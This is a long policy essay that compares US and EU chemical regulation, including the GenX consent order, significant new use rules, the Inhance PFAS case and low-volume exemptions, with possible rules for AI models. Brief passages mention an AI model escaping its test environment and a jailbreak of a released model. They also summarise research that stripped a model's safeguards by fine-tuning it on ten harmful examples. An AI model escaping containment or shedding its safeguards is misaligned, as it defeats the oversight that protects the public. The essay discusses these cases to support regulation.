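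A daily dose of a chemical can be harmful even if the body clears it quickly. The rats in DuPont's 28-day study presumably cleared GenX quickly too, yet EPA's reviewer found effects on their blood and livers. GenX also persists in the environment, so people who drink contaminated water can take in each day what their bodies remove. GenX is probably less likely than PFOA to build up in people, but that alone could not establish a safe level in drinking water.

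### Which part of the review failed

EPA's prediction of the hazard was mostly right. It expected GenX to persist, and its reviewer identified the liver as a target. Its 2009 judgement that GenX had a less toxic profile than PFOA was more doubtful. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Declares GenX Most Toxic of ‘Forever Chemicals’ Quartet* (2021) reported that the agency had ranked GenX the most hazardous of the four PFAS it had assessed. PFOA's reference dose was then 20 nanograms, which was higher than GenX's. In 2024, however, EPA used studies of people to cut PFOA's reference dose to 0.03 nanograms, a hundredth of the figure for GenX, so the 2009 comparison may have been correct. It was still of little use for protecting people, because a chemical can be less toxic than PFOA and harmful in tiny amounts.

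The prediction of exposure was worse. EPA noted that DuPont was collecting its waste for incineration and planned to develop ways to recycle it, but the public version of EPA's assessment does not mention the byproduct already flowing into the river. The 99 percent rule also did not cap total releases. Under the rule, a plant that used 10 tonnes of GenX a year could release 100 kilograms, enough to bring 10 trillion litres of clean water up to the 2024 limit.

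The largest gap in the order's legal scope was its exemption for GenX "produced, without separate commercial intent, only as a 'byproduct'". DuPont had to control GenX that it made on purpose, but not GenX that formed as waste. The John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank in North Carolina, also reads the order this way. In June 2017 the state's environment secretary, Michael Regan, said the company was "not breaking the law".

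Water-pollution rules could have covered the waste, but the state regulator did not know about it. By September 2017 the regulator was accusing DuPont and Chemours of misrepresentation, threatening to suspend the plant's permit, and asking Chemours to let EPA share information that the companies had submitted as confidential. EPA knew about the chemical, but confidentiality made it harder to combine its knowledge with that of the state, which was responsible for the river.

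EPA also did little to check that DuPont was obeying the order. *EPA Toxic Substances Control Act Consent Orders Need Better Coordination* (2020), a report by the agency's Office of Inspector General, found that until June 2017 EPA had only reviewed information from the manufacturer. EPA first inspected the site for compliance with TSCA after the newspaper reports. The regional inspectors did not know the order existed until headquarters asked them to inspect, and EPA had not consulted its enforcement office on the 99 percent rule that office was supposed to enforce. EPA staff defended the figure as stringent but achievable. The agency promised a searchable database of orders and a consultation role for the enforcement office, but the Inspector General considered that role too weak because it did not require the office's approval.

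In February 2019 EPA accused Chemours of breaking the 99 percent rule at Washington Works, which used GenX from Fayetteville. Inspectors there had to use the plant's discharge reports to estimate the share released, and they had no figures for releases to air. EPA's notice also listed violations at Fayetteville Works, but none of those were violations of the consent order.

EPA was also slow to use the test results. In August 2011 it acknowledged receiving studies the order required, but it did not publish even a draft reference dose until 2018. Had EPA published one earlier, North Carolina would have had something better than its first estimate when the news broke.

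The warnings were correct, but EPA acted on them too narrowly and then failed to follow up. Better enforcement alone would not have prevented the contamination, because even full compliance with the order would have left the byproduct flowing into the river.

### Successor models and models used only inside a company

AI developers often describe a new model by comparing it with the last one, and such comparisons tend to focus on the older product's best-known fault. GenX was designed to leave the body faster than PFOA, and a new AI model might likewise refuse dangerous requests that its predecessor answered. Even a real improvement of this kind can reveal little about the new product's other hazards.

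EPA applied PFOA's workplace limit to GenX until it had evidence for a different one. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to keep the previous model's safeguards on a new model until someone has tested the new one. Those safeguards would be only a minimum, because a successor is usually more capable and may need stronger ones.

Percentage targets would have the same weakness for AI as for GenX. A filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous requests lets through 100 if it receives 10,000 and 10,000 if it receives a million. A developer could meet the target every year while the number of dangerous answers rose as usage grew.

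The byproduct exemption resembles an AI law that applies only when a developer releases a model to the public. Under such a law, a company could run the same model internally without review, and GPT-5.6 Sol's escape from its test environment shows that harm can begin during internal use. The comparison is imperfect because Fayetteville Works discharged GenX as part of its normal operations, whereas a model on a company's own computers affects outsiders only if it escapes, someone steals it, or the company uses it for something that reaches them.

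In one respect, though, internal AI use is harder to oversee. Scientists could find GenX by testing river water without the company's permission, but outsiders have no comparable way to detect what a developer's unreleased models are doing. A regulator would need reports from the developer and the right to check those reports by inspecting its systems.

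## Rules for new uses of chemicals already on the market

EPA reviews a new chemical for particular uses in particular quantities. The company must estimate its largest annual output during the first three years and the share going to each use, for example half to coatings and half to inks (EPA, 2018). Once the chemical is on the TSCA Inventory, that review does not stop the company or a competitor from using the chemical in a furniture spray. Someone who inhales the spray may take in far more of it than someone who touches dried ink.

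In a significant new use rule (SNUR), EPA names certain uses of a chemical as significant and new. Anyone who wants to make, import or process the chemical for one of those uses must notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand and wait for its decision, as they would for a new chemical.

### How EPA decides that a use is significant and new

TSCA requires EPA to consider four factors before it calls a use significant and new:

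- how much of the chemical companies are likely to make and process
- how far the use changes the type or form of people's or the environment's exposure
- how far the use increases the size and duration of that exposure
- how companies are likely to make, process, distribute and dispose of the chemical.

All four concern exposure. EPA may also consider toxicity, but it does not have to show that the use is dangerous. In *Long-Chain Perfluoroalkyl Carboxylate and Perfluoroalkyl Sulfonate Chemical Substances; Significant New Use Rule* (2020), EPA explains that it does not base these rules on an extensive evaluation of hazard, exposure or risk. EPA does that evaluation only when a company files a notice, because it then has a specific plan to assess.

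This makes the rules quick to write. According to Beveridge & Diamond, EPA published 64 final SNURs and proposed 56 more in the first half of 2026, all for chemicals that had gone through premanufacture review.

Many SNURs extend one company's restrictions to other companies. A consent order binds only the company that signed it, so a competitor could otherwise make the same chemical without the protective equipment or pollution controls that the order requires. EPA must therefore start work on a SNUR, or decide not to issue one, within 90 days of issuing an order. The SNUR usually defines any departure from the order's terms as a significant new use. For example, if the order forbids the first company to discharge the chemical into rivers, a competitor can start production without filing anything unless it plans to discharge the chemical into rivers, in which case it must notify EPA and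 wait.

A notice for a new use, like a premanufacture notice, usually requires no new tests. EPA also depends on companies to recognise that they are starting a new use. In June 2026, EPA announced a proposed $450 million settlement with Chemours over PFAS pollution. Beveridge & Diamond report that the complaint also accused the company of filing inadequate notices, or none, for new chemicals and new uses.

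### The 2020 rule on long-chain PFAS

The 2020 rule covers chemicals with a chain of 7 to 20 fully fluorinated carbon atoms, along with their salts and the chemicals that break down into them. It includes PFOA but not GenX, whose chain is too short. The main manufacturers had promised to phase out many of these chemicals by the end of 2015, but that promise did not bind other companies. Without a rule, another company could have started making PFOA without telling EPA.

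EPA proposed the rule on January 21, 2015, and published the final version in July 2020, after Congress had set a deadline. For PFOA, any use that was not ongoing on the day of the proposal counts as a significant new use. EPA chose that date so that companies could not escape the rule by starting a use while the agency was drafting it. A company that had started a new use in the meantime had to stop before the rule took effect, file a notice and wait for EPA to review it.

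Suppose that in 2021 a clothing company wants to import jackets with PFOA in their water-repellent coating, and that nobody was importing such jackets in January 2015. SNURs normally exempt imported finished goods, but this one covers goods with such a coating because studies had shown that the chemicals escape from coatings. The importer has to file a notice at least 90 days before the first shipment. EPA estimated that this would cost a large company about $23,000, including a $16,000 fee, and a small one about $10,000. The agency would then make one of the same five findings as for a new chemical. Given what EPA knows about PFOA, it would very probably restrict or ban the import, so most companies would choose another coating rather than file.

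An importer can make that choice only if it knows what is in the coating. EPA acknowledged that some importers don't know. It estimated that testing a product costs $150 on average but did not require the test.

EPA also had to know which uses were ongoing, and it relied on market research and on what companies told it. In 2015 it believed that companies were still importing certain fluorinated plastics made with PFOA, so it left them out of the proposal. It later heard that this use of PFOA had ended, but it did not add the plastics to the final rule because it had never asked for public comment on including them. This meant companies could resume the abandoned use without notifying EPA. EPA had also failed to identify a large ongoing use that dated back to 1983.

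### The Inhance case

Inhance Technologies, a Texas company, treats plastic containers with fluorine to form a barrier that keeps their contents from leaking through the walls. Its customers use the treatment to meet federal limits on leakage and evaporation, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *What's New?* The containers hold pesticides, fuel and household chemicals, and *DC Circuit dismisses case for fast-tracked PFAS review* (Borst, 2026) also lists fertilisers and condiments. The process also forms PFAS, including PFOA, which can seep into whatever the container holds. Inhance made them unintentionally and, according to the court that later heard the case, unknowingly.

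The 2020 rule took effect that September. That same month, according to an EPA (2024) timeline, the agency learned that a mosquito insecticide contained PFAS, which it later traced to an Inhance container. In March 2022 EPA accused Inhance of breaking the rule and told the company to change its process or stop any fluorination that created PFAS. Inhance did neither, and in December 2022 it filed notices for nine PFAS while denying that the rule applied to it. The government sued the company in Pennsylvania the same month.

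EPA decided on the notices in December 2023. It found that PFOA and two similar chemicals presented an unreasonable risk that only a ban on making them could prevent, and it ordered Inhance to stop. In a second order, EPA barred Inhance from making the other six, which it said *might* present such a risk, at least until the company had done more tests. Inhance said the orders would bankrupt it and asked the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit to overturn them.

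The case depended on the meaning of "new", which TSCA does not define. Inhance argued that a use is new if it began recently, while EPA argued that it is new if the agency had not previously known about it. While drafting the rule, EPA had invited companies to report their ongoing uses and had exempted the ones they reported, but Inhance had not reported its own.

The court ruled for Inhance on March 21, 2024. The opinion by Judge Wilson (2024), in *Inhance Technologies, L.L.C. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, gives two main reasons. First, the law requires notice "before" manufacture and requires EPA to consider "projected" volumes and "reasonably anticipated" methods, words that fit a planned process better than one that has been running for forty years. Second, Section 6 of TSCA provides a separate procedure for restricting any chemical, old or new. That procedure requires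 EPA to weigh the costs of a restriction against its benefits, and EPA's definition would have let the agency skip this step for any old use it discovered late.

The court's other reason was that Inhance did not have fair warning. Neither version of the rule named fluorination among the industries it might affect, and Inhance could not have reported PFAS that it did not know it was making. One of the three judges agreed with the result but did not join the opinion.

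The argument from the text is strong, and EPA weakened its own position by writing in the 2020 rule that "Ongoing uses cannot be subject to a SNUR." The argument about fair warning is less convincing. EPA had said that its list of industries was not exhaustive, and by the time of the orders Inhance had known for at least 21 months that the agency considered its process covered. The orders also barred future production rather than punishing the company for past production.

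The ruling gives companies less reason to investigate their own processes. A company that failed to find and report an old use risked losing its exemption under EPA's reading, but the court's reading keeps the use exempt from the SNUR whether or not the company looked for it.

### What happened after the ruling

The court said that EPA could still regulate the process under Section 6. In April 2024, the Center for Environmental Health (2024) and six other groups petitioned the agency to do so by banning the three most dangerous PFAS formed in the containers. EPA granted the petition in July and promised to begin "promptly". That September, EPA (2024) asked the public to send information by late November.

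E&E News' *EPA ditches 'forever chemicals' suit* reports that the government also dropped its Pennsylvania lawsuit, and that up to 200 million containers a year are affected. In the copy posted by PEER, one of the groups behind the petition, former EPA deputy administrator Bob Sussman points out that the Pennsylvania court did not have to follow the Fifth Circuit. EPA could therefore have asked a second court to rule on the meaning of "new".

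PEER and the Center for Environmental Health sued EPA in July 2024 to make it act faster. According to ELR's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Zeldin* (2026), a trial court held that the agency had met any duty to start regulating when it published the request for comment. An appeals court dismissed the case on May 1, 2026, without deciding whether EPA had moved fast enough. It dismissed the case because the two groups have no traditional members and it would not let them sue on behalf of their staff, supporters and board, as Desharnais explains in *D.C. Circuit Rejects Proposed Expansion of Associational Standing*.

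The administration published its list of planned regulations in July 2026. None of the PFAS rules on it, which Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes PFAS Rulemakings* summarises, covers fluorinated containers. Nearly six years after EPA learned of the contaminated insecticide, it had neither banned the process nor completed the weighing of costs and benefits that the court said the company was entitled to.

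A rule that applies only to new uses doesn't cover an existing use that nobody had noticed. But Section 8(e) of TSCA requires a company to tell EPA immediately when it obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that its chemical presents a substantial risk, however old the use. The report only informs EPA, which still has to go through Section 6 to stop the use.

### New uses, modifications and discoveries in AI

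A law for AI models could copy the SNUR, but it would have to separate three events that are easily confused. In a new use, someone applies a model to a different task or in a different setting. A modification changes the model's weights, or the tools, filters or computing power around them. The third event is the discovery of a capability in a model that has not changed.

| Event | Who probably knows first | Who could notify a regulator |
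|---|---|---|
| New use | The customer | The customer, or a developer that monitors use |
| Modification | Whoever makes the change | Whoever makes the change, or a developer that hosts it |
| Newly discovered capability | The developer, an outside tester, a user or an attacker | The developer once it learns of the capability, or an outside tester |

Suppose a biotechnology company connects a model to an automated laboratory, so that the model can run experiments as well as suggest them. This is plainly significant by the standards of a SNUR, because it changes how the model can affect people. The company, rather than the developer, should notify the regulator, because the company knows what it has connected, while the developer may see only requests to a tool with an uninformative name. Businesses connect models to tools far too often for the regulator to review every case, so it would have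 to name a few dangerous connections in advance, such as those to equipment that makes DNA. A SNUR would suit this case well, because the new use starts on a definite date and the person who starts it knows about it.

Fine-tuning, in which customers train a developer's model further on their own examples, is harder to handle. Many developers allow it. In 2023 Qi and colleagues removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards somewhat. A customer may therefore not know that its training has made a model more dangerous, much as Inhance did not know about the byproduct of its process. If the training takes place on the developer's computers, the developer can test the result before the customer uses it, and is better placed to submit the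 notice.

The third example is a dangerous ability that someone discovers months after release. An outside researcher might find that a new way of prompting, combined with more computing time, lets a model carry out a cyberattack that it had failed in the developer's tests. The model has not changed and people have been using it all along, so this is the closest parallel to Inhance. If a court read an AI law the way the Fifth Circuit read TSCA, the developer would not have to notify anyone. The developer is also not always the first to know. In the Claude Fable 5 case, another company found the jailbreak and told officials.

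An AI law therefore needs a duty triggered by new knowledge of a danger as well as one triggered by change. A developer that obtained credible evidence of a dangerous ability would have to report it within a fixed number of days, and outside testers would need a way to report such evidence too. The regulator would also need the power to impose temporary limits on a model already in use, or it could wait for years, as EPA has with the containers. Like TSCA's duty to hand over existing test results, a duty to report discoveries would give companies a reason not to test. Requiring developers to retest their models on a schedule would reduce that problem.

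Legislators writing AI rules could also copy the way a SNUR extends one company's restrictions to its competitors. Anthropic complained that the government had shut down its model over flaws that other public models could also find. A general rule would have put the same limits on every model with the same ability. It would be harder to write than a SNUR because no two developers' models are identical, whereas PFOA is the same chemical whichever company makes it. The rule would have to define which models it covers by what they can do in tests.

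### What the EU code and California's law require after release

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, already contains duties of both kinds. A developer that signs the code must update its safety report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples of such grounds include further training, access to additional tools, more computing power during use, serious incidents, and new evidence that the original tests were inaccurate. If the developer itself changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new risk assessment before offering the changed version. For its most capable models, it must generally send the European Commission an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

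The code would therefore cover a dangerous ability discovered late, if the developer hears of it. The Commission's powers to restrict or recall a model do not depend on newness either, so a European developer could not use Inhance's defence.

Europe's rules for customers are weaker. Under guidelines the Commission also issued in July 2025, a customer that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training on ten examples uses a tiny fraction of that. The original developer could still have to update its report if it learned that such changes were making its model unsafe.

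California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model. The largest developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial, so in practice each one sets its own threshold. The law requires much less when a developer discovers a new hazard in a model it has already released. Most of the incidents that developers have to report involve actual death, injury or other catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If a developer found in a routine test that its released model could help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody had yet been hurt, it would not have to report an incident, and only its own framework might require it to act.

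### Why published weights defeat a duty on the developer

Each of these duties assumes that the developer can see what happens to its model or do something about it. That is largely true of a model that runs on the developer's own computers. Once the developer has published the weights, anyone can connect a copy to new tools or train it further without telling the developer, which then cannot report the change. The developer can still learn of a dangerous ability from its own research, but it can do little more than warn the public.

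A SNUR avoids this problem by placing the duty on everyone who makes, imports or processes the chemical. That works because chemical production needs factories and supplies, and because importers must certify that their shipments comply with the rules. Someone who downloads a model and trains it further at home needs no factory and certifies nothing. A law could still require large businesses that modify published models to notify a regulator, but people who would misuse a model are especially unlikely to do so.

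EPA had a similar but milder problem with long-chain PFAS. Its 2020 rule does not cover the recycling of old products that contain them, because those products were already in circulation and being recycled.

The duty to notify therefore has to apply before a developer publishes a model's weights. A regulator that had reviewed the model only for use on the developer's computers could classify publishing its weights as a significant new use. The developer would then have to give notice and wait for a decision while it still held the only copy.

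## Low-volume exemptions for chemicals and compute thresholds for AI

Regulators do not have the staff to examine every new product closely, so many laws use quantity to decide how much scrutiny a product gets. A chemical company knows how much it plans to make before it has tested anything, and inspectors can check the figure against production records. Legislators chose training computation as the measure for AI models for much the same reasons. Developers know it roughly in advance, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says regulators can readily verify it.

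### The US exemptions

TSCA allows EPA to exempt a new chemical from the full 90-day review if the agency determines that the chemical "will not present an unreasonable risk". The low-volume exemption covers chemicals that a company makes or imports at up to 10,000 kilograms a year. The company files a notice 30 days before it starts. The limit used to be 1,000 kilograms, but EPA (1995) raised it to reduce paperwork and bring lower-risk chemicals to market sooner.

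The current rules, in the eCFR's *Premanufacture Notification Exemptions*, contain several safeguards. The company must keep to the sites, uses and pollution controls described in its application. If the company doesn't know how much of the chemical workers will take in, EPA generally assumes a higher amount than even the most exposed person would take in. If a second company applies to make the same chemical, EPA considers their combined output. EPA can also refuse an exemption because it cannot resolve a question in 30 days, and the company then has to file an ordinary notice.

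The exemption's "will not" standard is stricter than the "not likely" standard of a full review, yet EPA has a third of the time to apply it and cannot order tests. The exemption therefore suits chemicals that resemble well-understood ones, and EPA will often have to refuse it for unfamiliar ones. Until January 2025, a company could start production if EPA had not acted within 30 days. Companies now have to wait for approval, which Beveridge & Diamond report often takes longer than 30 days.

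A second exemption has no volume limit but requires very low releases and exposure. Consumers may not inhale the chemical or get it on their skin, its concentration in rivers may not exceed 1 part per billion, and nobody may take in more than 1 milligram a year from drinking water. These limits are the same for every chemical unless EPA approves a higher one, so they can be too high for a potent chemical such as GenX. For a 70-kilogram adult, 1 milligram a year is about 39 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day, or 13 times EPA's reference dose for GenX. EPA could refuse the exemption if it knew a chemical was this potent, but it may not know the potency of an untested one.

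The third exemption, for polymers, depends on chemistry rather than quantity. The company decides for itself whether its polymer qualifies, then reports the number of new exempt polymers by the following January 31. It does not have to tell EPA what they are unless the agency asks for its records. Most qualifying polymers have large molecules, with few small fragments that could enter cells. The exemption generally excludes polymers that are likely to break down into smaller molecules and positively charged polymers, some of which damage fish gills. In 2010 EPA also excluded many fluorinated polymers because it could no longer conclude that they were safe enough.

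### The European tonnage bands

Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, the data a company must supply depends on how much of a substance it makes or imports each year. The bands start at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, according to a summary by CNRS, the French national research organisation. Each band adds to the requirements of the one below, though companies can sometimes justify leaving out a test.

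| Annual quantity | Main tests that the band adds |
|---|---|
| 1 tonne | Irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, lethal dose when swallowed, short-term harm to water fleas and algae, speed of breakdown |
| 10 tonnes | Effects of doses repeated over 28 days, mutations in mammalian cells, a first check for reproductive harm, short-term toxicity to fish |
| 100 tonnes | Effects of doses repeated over 90 days, birth defects in one species, long-term toxicity to fish and water fleas, accumulation in fish |
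| 1,000 tonnes | Birth defects in a second species, a fuller study of reproduction and, in some cases, cancer |

The second European band begins at the US low-volume limit of 10,000 kilograms, or 10 tonnes. A company that makes 9 tonnes of a new chemical a year therefore needs no particular tests in the United States but about half a dozen in Europe. But registration doesn't guarantee complete data. In one decision, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) had to request two tests from the lowest band, on the growth of aquatic plants and on how readily the substance breaks down.

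For the two highest tonnage bands, a company registers with a proposal and a timetable for the additional tests, as reachonline.eu's *Annex IX* explains, so the chemical may be on sale before anyone has run them. These tests normally include one for accumulation in fish. A persistent chemical made at 50 tonnes a year, below those bands, may never undergo that test unless something else about it raises concern.

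Polymers do not need to be registered at all. The European Commission had considered requiring registration, but in 2026 it decided not to reopen the regulation, and the National Law Review reports that the Commission appears to have dropped the idea.

### How about 600 PFAS entered through the low-volume exemption

By July 2021 about 600 PFAS had low-volume exemptions, according to EPA (2021). Each exemption allowed up to 10,000 kilograms a year, so companies could have made about 6,000 tonnes a year in total. The real total was probably much lower, but the public cannot check it because actual production levels are often secret, as Liskow and Ellis point out in *Companies are not withdrawing PFAS exemptions on their own; EPA should*.

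EPA first tried persuasion, asking companies in 2016 to give up exemptions for 82 long-chain PFAS. Companies withdrew more than half. EPA made a broader appeal in 2021, but after eleven months companies had given up less than 3 percent of the exemptions, according to Liskow and Ellis, who work for the Environmental Defense Fund. The 2016 appeal probably succeeded because the main manufacturers had already promised to phase out many long-chain PFAS.

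EPA also began examining new applications more strictly. Between 2021 and the end of 2024, it reviewed eight applications for PFAS and refused them all because it had identified risks, could not finish the review in 30 days, or both. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) turned this practice into a rule. Since January 2025, EPA has had to reject any low-volume or low-release application for a PFAS without reviewing it, and the company must file an ordinary notice instead.

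Some companies and trade groups objected that PFAS are too varied to treat as one group and that EPA lacked evidence that all of them pose a risk. EPA agreed that they vary and said it was not declaring them all dangerous. It argued that because so few PFAS have been tested, it could rarely expect to find within 30 days that one "will not" present an unreasonable risk. This is a good answer because the rule doesn't ban any PFAS and only moves them to a longer review in which EPA can demand tests.

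The rule left existing exemptions in place. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Comments on "Updates to New Chemicals Regulations"* (2023) had urged EPA to revoke them all, arguing that the agency could no longer make the finding that an exemption requires. EPA said it would consider revoking them one at a time. This favors a chemical whose maker applied earlier over an equally unknown one, just as TSCA favors chemicals that were already on the market in 1976.

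The Environmental Defense Fund also wanted EPA to exclude every chemical that persists, accumulates in living things and is toxic. EPA chose to judge these chemicals case by case. It expected to refuse most of them but thought some might be safe in closed systems, such as those for making semiconductors. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the case-by-case approach on August 26 in *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The ruling also ended the United Auto Workers' challenge to the 2024 rule. Congress may still change the exemptions, as the Senate draft would write modified versions of them into the statute, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026).

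The volume limit failed for PFAS partly because it applies to how much a company makes in a year, while a persistent chemical accumulates for decades. If 100 kilograms of a chemical escape into a lake every year and its half-life is one month, the amount in the lake levels off at about 12 kilograms. With a half-life of 50 years, it eventually reaches about 7,200 kilograms. The limit also doesn't account for potency, and it applies to each chemical separately, so hundreds of similar chemicals can each qualify for the exemption even if their combined effect is large.

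### The AI thresholds and how to calculate training computation

AI laws count training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The main thresholds in Europe, California and New York are:

| Rule | Training computation | What the threshold means |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines of 2025 | More than 10^23 FLOP | The model probably counts as general-purpose if it can also generate language, images or video |
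| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 and New York's law | More than 10^26 FLOP | The model counts as a frontier model |

Each threshold in the table is at least ten times the one before it. California counts the computation used for the original training and any later training by the developer. The EU also counts the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data.

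The standard estimate of training computation is:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments in the training data. Processing a fragment takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six per weight for each fragment.

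Two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, released in July 2024, fall on either side of the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. The larger has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of text), so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The smaller has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24. Neither would count as a frontier model in California. The larger model took about six times as much computation to train but scored only slightly higher on a standard test of general knowledge, with 87 percent against 84.

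For models that use only some of their weights at a time, the formula should count only the active weights. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each fragment. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments, so the estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion weights would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

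### Why computation is a different kind of measure from volume

Production volume is a proxy for exposure to a chemical, not for its toxicity, because people cannot take in more of a chemical than exists. Training computation is a proxy for hazard, because models trained with more of it tend to be able to do more, including more harmful things. It does not measure exposure, because a developer can offer the same trained model to ten people or a billion.

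The two measures therefore fail in different ways. A volume limit can miss a potent chemical made in small amounts. A computation threshold can miss a weak model with many users, such as a chatbot that gives slightly harmful advice to millions of people. It can also miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently, even though it is supposed to identify dangerous models.

Volume is also a more stable measure of exposure than compute is of capability. Ten tonnes of a chemical can expose people to as much of it today as in 1995, but the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year because developers keep finding better methods and data. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. If that continued, matching a 2025 model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take only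 about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 2028, which is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### Cheaper training, distillation and computing time in use

In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3, another model with 70 billion weights, and said that it performed about as well as the 405-billion-weight model from July. Better training after the main run had made up for most of the difference in computation. The next month, DeepSeek released R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained further in reasoning. In mathematics and programming, it roughly matched o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model on general release. By the formula, R1 was probably below the EU's threshold, so a regulator that relied on computation alone would have missed one of the most capable models then available.

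Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. In 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 chips, less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation used in the original training. The model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 27 to 50 percent. Counting the extra computation would barely change the model's total, and neither California nor the EU counts the computation used to train the stronger model.

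The researchers then made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised the score to 57 percent. The competition has only 30 problems, so this second gain was two more correct answers. But AISI's hacking tests also show that the computing time spent running a model affects what it can do, and training thresholds don't count that time.

That time is becoming much cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on one test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. These figures cover using a model rather than training one, and they reflect cheaper chips as well as better models, so they do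 not show that training computation has fallen as fast. They do mean that an attacker with a fixed budget can make far more attempts each year than the year before with a model of the same ability.

The evidence is less damaging if a threshold is meant to find the first model with a dangerous ability. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, and methods that use little computation often reproduce what a model trained with much more has already done. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in 2023 that the developers with the most computation will usually discover new abilities first, even as better methods spread those abilities to everyone else. If they are right, a high threshold can give regulators an early warning. It cannot keep the ability out of later models that need less computation, so the warning is only useful if society uses the time to prepare.

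### Computation as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute only to choose which models to examine, and should rely on other evidence to decide what developers must do. On this view, a threshold that includes some harmless models does little damage, because those models only have to undergo tests. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, many of which were no longer among the most capable. Leaving out a dangerous model is a more serious error, because it might never be examined.

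EPA's low-volume exemption reduces this second error by giving chemicals made in small volumes a short review rather than none. The EU has a partial equivalent for AI, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's law grants no such power. From 2027 a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but they would take effect only if the legislature adopted them.

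Legislators have considered three other ways to decide which models to cover:

| Basis | When the developer knows it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tested capability | After at least some training | The result depends on the tests and on the effort to bring out what the model can do |
| Spending | Before training | Falling prices let capable models slip below the limit |
| Number of users | After release | It comes too late for review before release, and nobody can count the users of published weights |

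Capability is the closest of the three to the hazard, and the federal order of June 2026 uses it to address hacking. But a law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would not cover a developer that had not tested for them. A law based on computation avoids this problem because it can require the developer to test.

Two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, show how much the choice of threshold matters. The May version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any others likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that this second test would have kept efficient new models covered. The final version replaced it with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, that requirement would have excluded a growing number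 of models, including some above the computation threshold. A spending limit is better suited to sparing small companies the cost of compliance. SB 53 uses a revenue threshold for this purpose, though a small company can also build a dangerous model.

A model's number of users is the nearest equivalent of a chemical's production volume. The AI Act includes it among the criteria for designating a model, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Counting users is a sensible way to find models that could cause minor harm to many people, but it would not identify a model that a single attacker could use to cause a disaster.

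A law could have the regulator use the amount of computation to decide which developers to contact before training, capability tests to set the conditions of release, and the number of users to decide how closely to monitor the model afterwards. Developers of models below the computation threshold could submit a few standard test results for a short review, like the one for low-volume chemicals.

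As in the rule on PFAS, regulators could also list models that cannot use the shorter route. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, similarly set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA (10^23 FLOP, compared with 10^26 for most models). It would also make sense to list models distilled from one above the main threshold, since they can acquire much of its ability with very little computation of their own.

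## Recombinant DNA: strict containment first, relaxation later

The quantity of a living organism is a poor guide to its danger, because a few escaped bacteria can multiply. Biologists faced this problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. They usually insert the joined DNA into a bacterium, which copies the foreign piece each time it divides and may also make the protein that the piece encodes.

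Nobody knew whether such bacteria could cause disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, imposed strict rules based on conjecture, then loosened them repeatedly over the next six years.

### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar conference

In June 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from the virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes cancer in hamster cells and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so Pollack feared that the experiment might cause cancer in people (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). Berg discussed the hazards with colleagues and dropped the experiment.

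Two years later Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms, which meant that many laboratories would soon be able to do similar work. Scientists at the conference where he spoke asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy formed a committee under Berg.

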